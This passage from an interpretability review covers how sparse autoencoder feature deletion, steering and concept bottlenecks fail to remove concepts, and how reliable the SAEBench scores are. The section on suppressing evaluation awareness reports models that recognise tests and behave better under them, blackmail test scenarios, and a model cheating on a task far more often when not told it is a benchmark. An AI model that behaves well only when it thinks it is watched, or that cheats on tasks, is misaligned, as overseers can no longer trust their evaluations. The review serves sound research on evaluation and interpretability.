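| More common in | Larger, sparser dictionaries | Larger, sparser dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Effect of zeroing the named feature | The concept survives in the other pieces | The concept survives wherever a narrow feature took over | Part of another concept goes too |

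Changing the size of the dictionary therefore trades one fault for another. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to avoid this tradeoff. They are trained so that the first few hundred features, for example, can reconstruct the representation on their own, as can the first few thousand, and so on. This encourages the early features to represent broad concepts and reduces absorption. But each early group is in effect a small dictionary, so hedging is worse in Matryoshka SAEs, according to *Feature Hedging*. Adjusting how much weight each group has in training improves the balance but doesn't eliminate either problem.

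### Deleting features by hand with SHIFT

These faults might not matter if a person could find and delete enough of the features that represent an unwanted concept together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

The researchers took biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset and kept only those of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this training data, so a classifier could fit the labels using either one. They trained a linear classifier on representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier had mostly learned gender. Its predictions matched profession only 61.9% of the time, but they matched gender 87.4% of the time when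 "nurse" was counted as "woman" and "professor" as "man".

SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much zeroing each SAE feature would change the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. Read the passages on which each feature is most active, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women in biographies of women.
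3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies, with the features still at zero.

Nobody using SHIFT needs biographies of male nurses or female professors, or has to know in advance that gender is the problem.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% in the gender column. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

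| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

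After further training, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on unbiased data. Choosing features by human judgement also worked as well on average as choosing them using gender labels, and better for the worst-served group. The advantage over neurons supports the idea that SAE features separate concepts better than single neurons do. Marks and colleagues also couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to judge them by hand, which is another reason to prefer features.

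The further training is a demanding test because gender still predicted every label in the training data. The classifier could have gone back to using gender if other features had offered an easy substitute for the deleted ones, but its gender score fell slightly. Further training mattered more in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Ablating 43 features raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, because it also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Training then raised accuracy to 95.0%, with a gender score of 52.4%. Ablating 43 random features changed almost nothing.

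These figures describe the information the profession classifier used. They don't show that gender was gone from the representation, and a new probe trained to predict gender might still have detected it. The deletion also left in place the reconstruction error, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the representations.

### Would deleting words have worked as well?

A language model converts each word or part of a word into its embedding before any layer takes context into account. An SAE feature at this stage can respond only to particular words, so zeroing a feature for "she" is much like deleting "she" from the text. Some of SHIFT's 55 features were like this.

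In their version of the experiment, reported in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy from 59% to 88% by ablating features at both the embedding and the later layers. Ablating at the embedding alone gave 86%, and at the later layers alone 84%. In another repetition, only ten of the 55 features were at the embedding. Ablating those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while ablating the other 45 gave 84% overall but only 58.5% for the worst group.

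The critics who ran the second repetition also tried simply deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a linear classifier on what remained, without ablating anything. It reached 93.7% on the balanced test and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training. This classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia-70M than SHIFT did. At SHIFT's layer, deleting words gave only 86.5%. With another model's embeddings, a classifier that used only the average of the word vectors reached 92.7%, so telling professors from nurses doesn't require much understanding of the text.

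The critics blamed the dataset, Bias in Bios, rather than SHIFT. They considered it too simple to show whether SHIFT works on concepts that don't correspond to particular words, such as the difference between a truthful answer and one that merely pleases the user. But the result also weakens the case for SHIFT, because if it succeeded here only by effectively deleting gendered words, it may fail where deleting words fails. The results from the later layers are weak evidence that SHIFT did more than that, since features there can also respond mainly to individual words. SHIFT still has one practical advantage over deleting words, which is that a person reading the features may notice an unwanted cue that nobody thought to look for.

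Word deletion succeeded even though De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender better than chance after removing the same kinds of words. The results probably differ because the classifiers were trained to predict different things. After the deletion, the remaining clues to gender were much weaker than the clues to whether someone was a nurse or a professor, so a classifier trained to predict profession would gain little accuracy from using them, while one trained to predict gender had no other clues to use.

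### Turning deletion into a score

SHIFT requires a person to read every candidate feature, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore turned it into an automatic score, spurious correlation removal (SCR). They train a biased classifier as in SHIFT, rank the SAE's features by how strongly they affect a probe for the unwanted concept, ablate the top N, and measure accuracy on balanced data:

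SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

A_biased is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. A score of 0 means the ablation did not change accuracy, and 1 means it raised accuracy to the unbiased classifier's level. SHIFT's own result before further training would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

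The concept that SCR deletes varies with the model and dataset. In Pythia-70M, biased classifiers relied mostly on gender, but in Gemma-2-2B they relied mostly on profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ablated profession features in Gemma and measured the improvement in predicting gender. They also used Amazon reviews, where the two concepts are product type and whether the reviewer liked the product. A language model can check that the selected features concern the unwanted concept, but scores with and without this check were closely correlated (0.81), so the faster version leaves it out.

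SCR needs data with two correlated labels. A second score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), needs only a set of classes, such as four professions. It uses one probe for each class and ablates the features that matter most to one probe at a time. Let Aⱼ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class j, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the ablation of the features for class i. As the benchmark applies it,

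TPP = average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i = j, minus average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i ≠ j

If ablating each profession's features lowers its own probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 points on average, TPP is 0.25. A low score can mean that the ablation missed most of the concept or that it also damaged other concepts.

*SAEBench* includes both scores. Karvonen and colleagues describe them as tests of completeness (whether a few features contain the whole concept) and isolation (whether different concepts have different features). Splitting and absorption should reduce completeness, and hedging should reduce isolation.

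Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports scores for four widely used SAEs, averaged over five runs:

| SAE | SCR, top 10 | SCR, top 50 | SCR, top 500 | TPP, top 10 | TPP, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.302 | 0.037 | 0.400 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 features | 0.128 | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.021 | 0.337 |
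| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 features | 0.121 | 0.182 | 0.241 | 0.017 | 0.127 |

In the largest of these SAEs, ablating the ten features most associated with the unwanted concept closed about 17% of the gap to an unbiased classifier. Ablating 500 closed about 35%, hardly more than ablating 50. In the smaller Gemma SAE, ablating 500 features worked worse than ablating 50, perhaps because many of the extra features contained information the classifier needed.

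These results are much worse than SHIFT's, but the tests differ. SHIFT ablated features throughout a very small model, including at the embedding, while SCR here ablates features at a single layer of larger models and averages over several pairs of classes. The number of layers doesn't determine the result by itself, since Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy on professors and nurses from 59% to 90% with one SAE at one layer of Pythia-70M.

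In the *SAEBench* experiments, the design of an SAE seemed to affect deletion. For most designs, SCR fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while for Matryoshka SAEs it generally rose. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated features, so they suggested that it came from splitting or absorption, rather than from a fixed number of ablations removing a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

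### How reliable are the scores?

Chanin, who worked on *SAEBench*, examined whether its scores measure SAE quality and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

His first test repeated each evaluation of the same SAE with five random seeds. SCR was moderately stable. For the 65,000-feature Gemma SAE, the score with ten ablations had a standard deviation of 0.008, so two SAEs measured once each would need to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be meaningful, or by about 0.09 with 500 ablations. TPP was far noisier with few ablations. With 50, it averaged 0.094, and the smallest meaningful difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the score.

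Retraining the same SAE from a different random starting point adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three starting points each. The variant with the best SCR score at five or ten ablations was different for each starting point. A researcher who trained each variant only once could easily have attributed a chance difference to the design.

For the second test, he followed four SAEs of two designs through training on 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A useful score should rise as an SAE improves, but with 500 ablations both SCR and TPP fell. With ten ablations, the standard setting, SCR still fell in two of the four SAEs. When Karvonen and colleagues introduced the scores, they had found that both rose on average over shorter training runs of 200 million tokens, and they treated this as evidence that the scores worked. But they had also noticed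 that an untrained SAE did relatively well on TPP when no language model checked the features.

The third test used artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin generated representations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. He then compared each SAE's scores with how closely its directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation is 1 when the two orderings agree and −1 when they are reversed:

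| Features ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

With 500 ablations, SAEs that had recovered the true features more accurately tended to get lower SCR scores. One plausible reason is that an accurate SAE represents the unwanted concept with only a few features, so most of the 500 ablations remove something else. A less accurate SAE spreads the concept over more features, so more of the ablations help. TPP looks better in the right-hand column, but it was negatively correlated with a second measure of quality, whether features were active at the right times.

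SCR with ten ablations tracked quality in this test, but not reliably. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activities, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. When he changed the artificial data, for instance by making features occur more often, the correlation between SCR and quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

The audit's training test used only one language model, and the artificial data may not closely resemble real representations. SCR can still distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, even if it can't reliably rank the working ones. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma SAE's features, so that zeroing a feature subtracted the wrong direction, the score fell from 0.208 to about zero.

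The conclusions most at risk are the comparisons between SAEs. The finding that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well is not just noise between runs, since the two Gemma SAEs differ by 0.11 with ten ablations, and about 0.03 would have been enough to distinguish them. But a lower SCR score doesn't establish that the larger dictionary is worse, and it is even weaker evidence that splitting or absorption is responsible. The apparent advantage of Matryoshka SAEs needs support from other tests for the same reason. The evidence for absorption is unaffected, because it comes from ablating individual features and observing how the model spells.

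The 17% and 35% figures also still accurately describe particular edits. After ten ablations, more than four fifths of the gap between the classifier and its unbiased counterpart remained, and the result varied little between runs. But because even a perfect dictionary can score below an imperfect one, we can't tell from these figures whether the problem was the SAE, the choice of features to ablate or the way the classifier combined them. A developer who wants to delete a particular concept would learn more by ablating the candidate features and training new probes on the result than by choosing the SAE with the highest SCR score.

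## What survives in a language model when its features are suppressed?

The probes and classifiers used to score SAEs take only the edited representation as input. In a language model, the layers after the edit can still use any information it left behind to determine what the model writes.

### The usual SAE edit

An SAE's copy of a representation is never exact, so anyone deleting a feature has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error, X − X̂. The standard practice, which Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) describe in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, is to decode the edited features and then add the error back:

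X′ = X̂′ + (X − X̂)

Here X̂′ is the decoder's output after the edit. The decoder is linear, so everything except the edited features cancels out. When feature j goes to zero, this leaves

X′ = X − h_j d_j

where h_j is the feature's activity and d_j is its direction.

The alternative, full replacement, passes on only X̂′ and discards the error. Suppose X = (3, 2, 1) and the dictionary has features only along the first two axes. The SAE's copy is (3, 2, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). If we zero the first feature, the usual edit gives (0, 2, 1) and full replacement gives (0, 2, 0). If the third number also carries information about the concept, only full replacement removes it.

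Replacing a model's representations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions discards everything the SAE failed to copy. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) did this at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, without deleting any features. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 in the best case, which used a new SAE design and gave each SAE an undamaged input. Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this damage and isolates the effect of the chosen feature, but edits to the features then can't change anything contained in the error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) therefore treats an SAE's reconstruction accuracy as a limit on what an analysis of its features can establish.

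### What the reconstruction error can contain

The ordinary SAEs that Poduval and colleagues trained had 65,536 features, with 40 to 320 active at a time. They reproduced between 82% and 90% of the variance in Pythia's representations, leaving 10% to 18% as error. Variance is a squared quantity, so even an error with 10% of the variance is about 32% as long as the representation's distance from the average.

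The training objective helps explain how part of a concept ends up there. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c along a direction of length 1, and the SAE has a feature for exactly that direction. Training balances the squared error against the penalty on activity:

(c − h)² + λh

The minimum is at h = c − λ/2. If c = 1 and λ = 0.4, the feature's activity is 0.8 and the other 0.2 goes into the error. Zeroing the feature removes only the 0.8, and the 0.2 still passes to later layers. With the same λ, if c is 0.2 or less, the feature doesn't activate and the whole contribution stays in the error.

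Newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage but still drop weak signals. Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models set any activity below a learned threshold to zero, and another common design keeps only the k most active features. A weak signal of a concept can still matter because a later layer with a large weight can amplify it.

The variance in the reconstruction error is a poor guide to the error's importance. The new SAEs in *ReSAE* reproduced less of the variance than ordinary ones (78% to 86%), yet the model predicted text better with their reconstructions when each SAE received an undamaged input. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) also cites earlier evidence that the errors have their own structure. Cui and colleagues found that behaviour suppressed by an SAE edit can return, mainly through the reconstruction error, while the edited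 features stay suppressed.

Part of a concept may also remain outside the error, either in other features, as with absorption, or in earlier layers that the edit does not change.

### Understanding French without writing it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) tested whether suppressing a feature removes an ability or only the behaviour that displays it. The experiment suppressed features of Gemma 3 that respond to a single language, then separately measured how well the model could write, understand and translate that language.

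Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French. It could still understand French, and its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was intact. The paper concludes that the model's understanding of French and its tendency to write it depend on different mechanisms, and that such edits change a model's output without removing its knowledge.

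The feature clearly mattered, since one edit switched off a whole language in the output. But a name like "French" could describe either a feature that recognises French or one that makes the model write it. A company could suppress this feature to make a chatbot answer only in English, but not to stop it from reading French documents.

The experiment doesn't identify where the surviving knowledge is. The model may already represent the meaning of a French sentence before the edited layer, in which case the edit would affect only the language of the reply. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular facts, is consistent with this explanation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning mostly changed later layers and left the representations that languages share in early layers largely intact. Adding one direction to the representations restored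 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between knowledge and output in classifiers, so the gap is not unique to SAEs. Many unlearning methods appeared to work mainly because the final layer no longer lined up with the features it received, but those features still distinguished the supposedly forgotten classes.

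### How later layers compensate

Suppressing an important component of a language model can change the output less than expected, because later parts of the model often restore some of what was lost. This effect is called self-repair, and it means that a component may be important even if suppressing it causes only a small drop in performance.

Ablating a component can lower a model's score by less than the component contributed, an effect called "repair". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this effect comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one, rather than from backups that activate when it fails. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the score for the correct answer, other sources add 5, and a later neuron subtracts 3 because it responds to the first. The total is 12. Deleting the first neuron also removes the subtraction,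 so the total becomes 5. The score falls by 7 instead of 10, even though no other component has increased its contribution to the correct answer.

In one experiment, four language models had to judge whether a statement was true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they would have had for the partner statement shrank the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. The remaining 43% to 47% survived even though the most important neurons now had values that indicated the wrong answer.

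The researchers then varied the strength of that signal, λ, from normal (1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1), and measured how much other directions in the model supported the correct answer. For most of them, the result was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of a direction's contribution that comes from other sources, and the slope γ measures how the direction responds to the main neurons. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 had a negative slope, so they opposed the main neurons in the unedited model. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths to within a median of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switches on after a failure would instead stay flat until the signal was weak and then rise.

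Researchers first described some of these backups in GPT-2, an older model. Of the ten GPT-2 attention heads (components that move information between words) that the experiment could reach, seven followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal. The main experiment covers one task and one word of output, and the researchers chose directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

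Standing opposition may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, that retrieve information from earlier text. Heads that had been suppressing the retrieved word gradually stopped, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. But other heads also contributed more as the removals continued. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to these backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so something further along the path must have changed too.

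Random changes of the same size are a control here, as they were in the BERT experiments. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used this control in a vision model and found that the compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed. The size of the disturbance alone did not explain it.

Layers counteract each other even without an ablation. Each layer adds its output to the representation it receives. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.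 The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction also changed, roughly in proportion. Deleting part of the first contribution can therefore weaken the correction too, so the final representation changes less than the edit would suggest. They interpret each layer as writing provisional features that the next layer may cancel. An SAE trained at one layer finds both the provisional features and the lasting ones, and deleting a feature that the next layer was about to cancel would have little effect. They suggest that this also helps explain why steering a model often requires pushing features to extreme values.

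### Deleting several features or editing several layers

If the effects of features add up, an engineer can test each feature separately and delete the most influential ones, but this method fails when features are redundant. Suppose a model writes "she" whenever either of two features is active. When both are active, deleting one doesn't change the pronoun, but deleting both does. A search that ablates one feature at a time would therefore give each a score of zero.

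Ma and colleagues measured how far the effects of real features depart from a simple sum. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed many different subsets, and recorded the effect on a behaviour such as choosing a gendered pronoun or making a verb agree with its subject. They then calculated the share of the variation that a sum of individual effects failed to explain. That share is one third in the two-feature example. In Mistral-7B, it was typically about 2% for subject–verb agreement, compared with 12% when the researchers described the same part of the representation using randomly rotated directions. Learned features therefore come closer to having separate effects.

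Adding up the effects of individual features left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Recall of facts was less additive than agreement or simple copying in all three main models. Including the joint effects of pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996 across the 18 main comparisons. The gain was larger when the researchers steered a model with combinations of features on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

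These results are encouraging for edits within one layer. But the experiments kept the reconstruction error and all unselected features fixed, so they don't show how many features an engineer would have to delete to remove a concept.

Editing several layers could remove information that reappears after the first edit, but the edits' effects may overlap. In *ReSAE*, Poduval and colleagues measured how much prediction loss rose when they replaced representations at four layers at once, and compared this with the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. With ordinary SAEs, the joint increase was much smaller than the sum, especially when few features were active. One reason is that layers pass much of the same information forward, so separate SAEs represent it repeatedly. Another is that later SAEs receive representations already altered by the earlier replacements, which can differ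 from those they were trained on.

The new design trains each later SAE only on the part of its layer's activations that can't be linearly predicted from the previous selected layer. With at least 80 active features, the effect of editing several layers together was much closer to the sum of the effects of editing each one separately. This makes multi-layer edits easier to predict, but a concept can still survive in the SAE errors at every layer.

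### Suppressing awareness of being tested

AI developers now use feature suppression to check their own safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If developers could switch off this recognition without changing anything else, any change in behaviour would show how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed some of the features that were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Their activity suggested that the model recognized the scenario as artificial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing these features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

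Researchers usually suppress a feature by steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed vector v, as in X′ = X − αv. They can take v from SAE features or from the difference between representations of two contrasting sentences, such as one about a test and one about real use. Unlike zeroing a feature, steering can push the representation well past the point where the concept is absent. It also moves every correlated concept. If v = (0.8, 0.6), with test awareness first and suspicion of the user second, subtracting 5v lowers test awareness by 4 and suspicion by 3, so a rise in misbehaviour could come from either change.

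Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the evaluation-related features that became more active during Sonnet 4.5's training included one for "AI safety". Suppressing a feature like that might make a model less careful whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Results also varied between vectors. According to a summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, one vector eliminated explicit mentions of testing without changing the rate of misaligned behaviour, while another raised that rate to 8%.

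Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 had the same ambiguity. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that inhibiting test awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and had limited effects on other behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the edit would have damaged a useful safeguard, and the results would exaggerate the risk in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern in which cooperation with misuse increased but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

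A model may still recognise tests even when it mentions them less. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Opus 4.6's representations into text and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test but did not mention it. Steering the model reduced its spoken awareness of tests more reliably than its unspoken awareness. The French experiment showed the same gap between knowledge and output.

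### Can the effect be pinned on test awareness?

A common control is to repeat the experiment with a vector for an irrelevant concept. If only the test-awareness vector changes behaviour, test awareness is a plausible cause. The UK AI Security Institute ran this control on GLM-5, an open Chinese model, in the blackmail scenario. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that a vector derived from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector meant to suppress test awareness.

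The direction of the book vector mattered too. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically produced blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" produced frequent mentions of testing and no blackmail. Random damage to the model would not explain these opposite effects. The vector may have overlapped with a concept that affects both blackmail and mentions of testing, much as a proxy overlaps with a deleted feature. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably detected a real response to testing, but a single irrelevant vector cannot serve as a neutral baseline.

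Another experiment shows how a correlated concept can make a direction's name misleading. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to find a direction separating automated graders from human ones. Steering a Qwen model towards automated grading made it behave worse in scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage but had little effect on blackmail. A commenter on the post suggested that the model might associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation. Steering away from human graders would then suppress those associations, and the effect might have little to do with the model's beliefs about grading.

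A direction can even have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions that reliably detected a concept in a model's representations but suppressed that concept when the researchers used them to steer towards it. A direction's accuracy at predicting when a model is being tested is therefore weak evidence that subtracting it will make the model act as if it isn't being tested.

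A stronger check uses a model trained to respond to tests in a known way. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a language model to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Steering then made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt indicated a test. Because type hints are harmless, the model is unlikely to stop adding them merely because it has become less cautious. The result shows that the method can work, although a habit that researchers train on purpose may be easier to isolate than one that develops during ordinary training.

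*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it recognises a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero. Steering vectors worked less well than prompts.

If steering only partly removes recognition, an unchanged result is hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B and found almost no change in its self-preservation score. Amplifying test awareness reduced the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Before steering, only 0.8% of the model's answers contained test-related keywords, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The drop under amplification suggests that the model would behave differently if it suspected a test more often, provided that the steering vector changed only that suspicion.

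The question has become more pressing as models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, an automated review of its internals linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed.

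Changing the prompt provides a check that doesn't depend on naming a feature correctly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one task, and the sentence may have worked as a hint to behave well. But the test didn't edit the model's internals, so the drop can't be a side effect of a badly chosen vector.

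## Do concept bottlenecks hold only the concepts they name?

In a language model, a deleted concept can survive in the reconstruction error, in other features or in an earlier layer. A deleted concept can also survive in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The model's second half receives only one number for each named concept, but each number usually carries information about more than that concept. Fixing the "bone spur" unit at a neutral value may therefore not stop bone spurs from affecting the answer, because other units may still carry information about them.

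### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g, the half of the model that scores the concepts, and h, the half that computes the answer.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels, and fits h to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two halves meet only after training.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then trains h on g's scores.
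- Joint training fits both halves at once, minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error.

Joint training pushes g to include in its scores any information that improves the answer, as long as the concept error stays small. The weight λ sets the penalty for deviating from the concept labels.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They used the knee X-rays and ten clinical concepts from Koh and colleagues' arthritis grader. One clinical sign is a poor predictor of the overall grade, so a model using only that sign should make large errors. The table gives the typical error in the grade.

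| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

After joint training, a single unit predicted the grade almost as well as all ten did, and far better than the true value of the concept it was named after. The unit evidently held much of the information about the grade itself. Independent and sequential training gave results close to those from the true labels, which suggested that a bottleneck is safe from leakage if g is never trained on the task.

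### How a concept score carries extra information

Sequential training leaks too, because a concept score is a number between 0 and 1 and the concept is only a yes or a no. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the problem with points on a plane. Their points form four groups, and the concept is present in the upper two. Suppose a unit learns the concept perfectly and passes each point's height through the standard S-shaped curve to get a probability:

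| Concept | Height | Score | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Absent | −1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Present | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Present | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

Knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help with the task, because both answers are equally common whether it is present or absent. But the four scores differ, so a second network can learn that 0.12 and 0.73 mean one answer and 0.27 and 0.88 the other. When Lockhart and colleagues ran the experiment with points scattered around the four centres, a classifier was right 85.6% of the time when given the scores and 49.5% of the time when the scores were rounded to yes or no.

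Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had earlier found the same effect in images, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The bottleneck had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and with equal numbers of odd and even digits, a classifier using the true concepts could only guess.

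The concept network was trained first, without the task. A second network was then trained to predict odd or even from the concept network's two scores, and reached 69% accuracy.

The concept network learned to predict "no" for every image, but with varying confidence. The "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also reflects the image's position relative to the others. This score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so a score that only roughly tracks it can still predict this better than chance.

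How much extra information gets through depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In another of their experiments, the true concepts predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy. Scores from a sequentially trained network predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, although the network identified the concepts with only 87.0% accuracy. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 reduced the task accuracy to 89.5%. A CBM's high task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter to the task.

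### Two kinds of leakage

Bottleneck leakage takes two forms, both defined using mutual information. C denotes the true concept values and Ĉ the scores. I(A; B | C) is the number of bits of information A provides about B when C is known.

Task leakage: I(Y; Ĉ | C) > 0

Inter-concept leakage: I(Cᵢ; Ĉⱼ | Cⱼ) > 0, for two different concepts i and j

Task leakage means the scores help predict the answer even for someone who knows every true concept value. In the example with four groups of points, the scores provide one bit of information about the task that the concept doesn't. In the digit experiment, 69% accuracy on an even split implies at least 0.1 bits of this extra information.

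Inter-concept leakage occurs when one unit's score gives information about another unit's concept beyond what the true value of its own concept, Cⱼ, already gives. The definition treats Cⱼ as known because concepts can be correlated in the world. Even a perfect "bald" unit gives some clue about whether a person has a beard, which reflects that correlation and not a fault in the unit.

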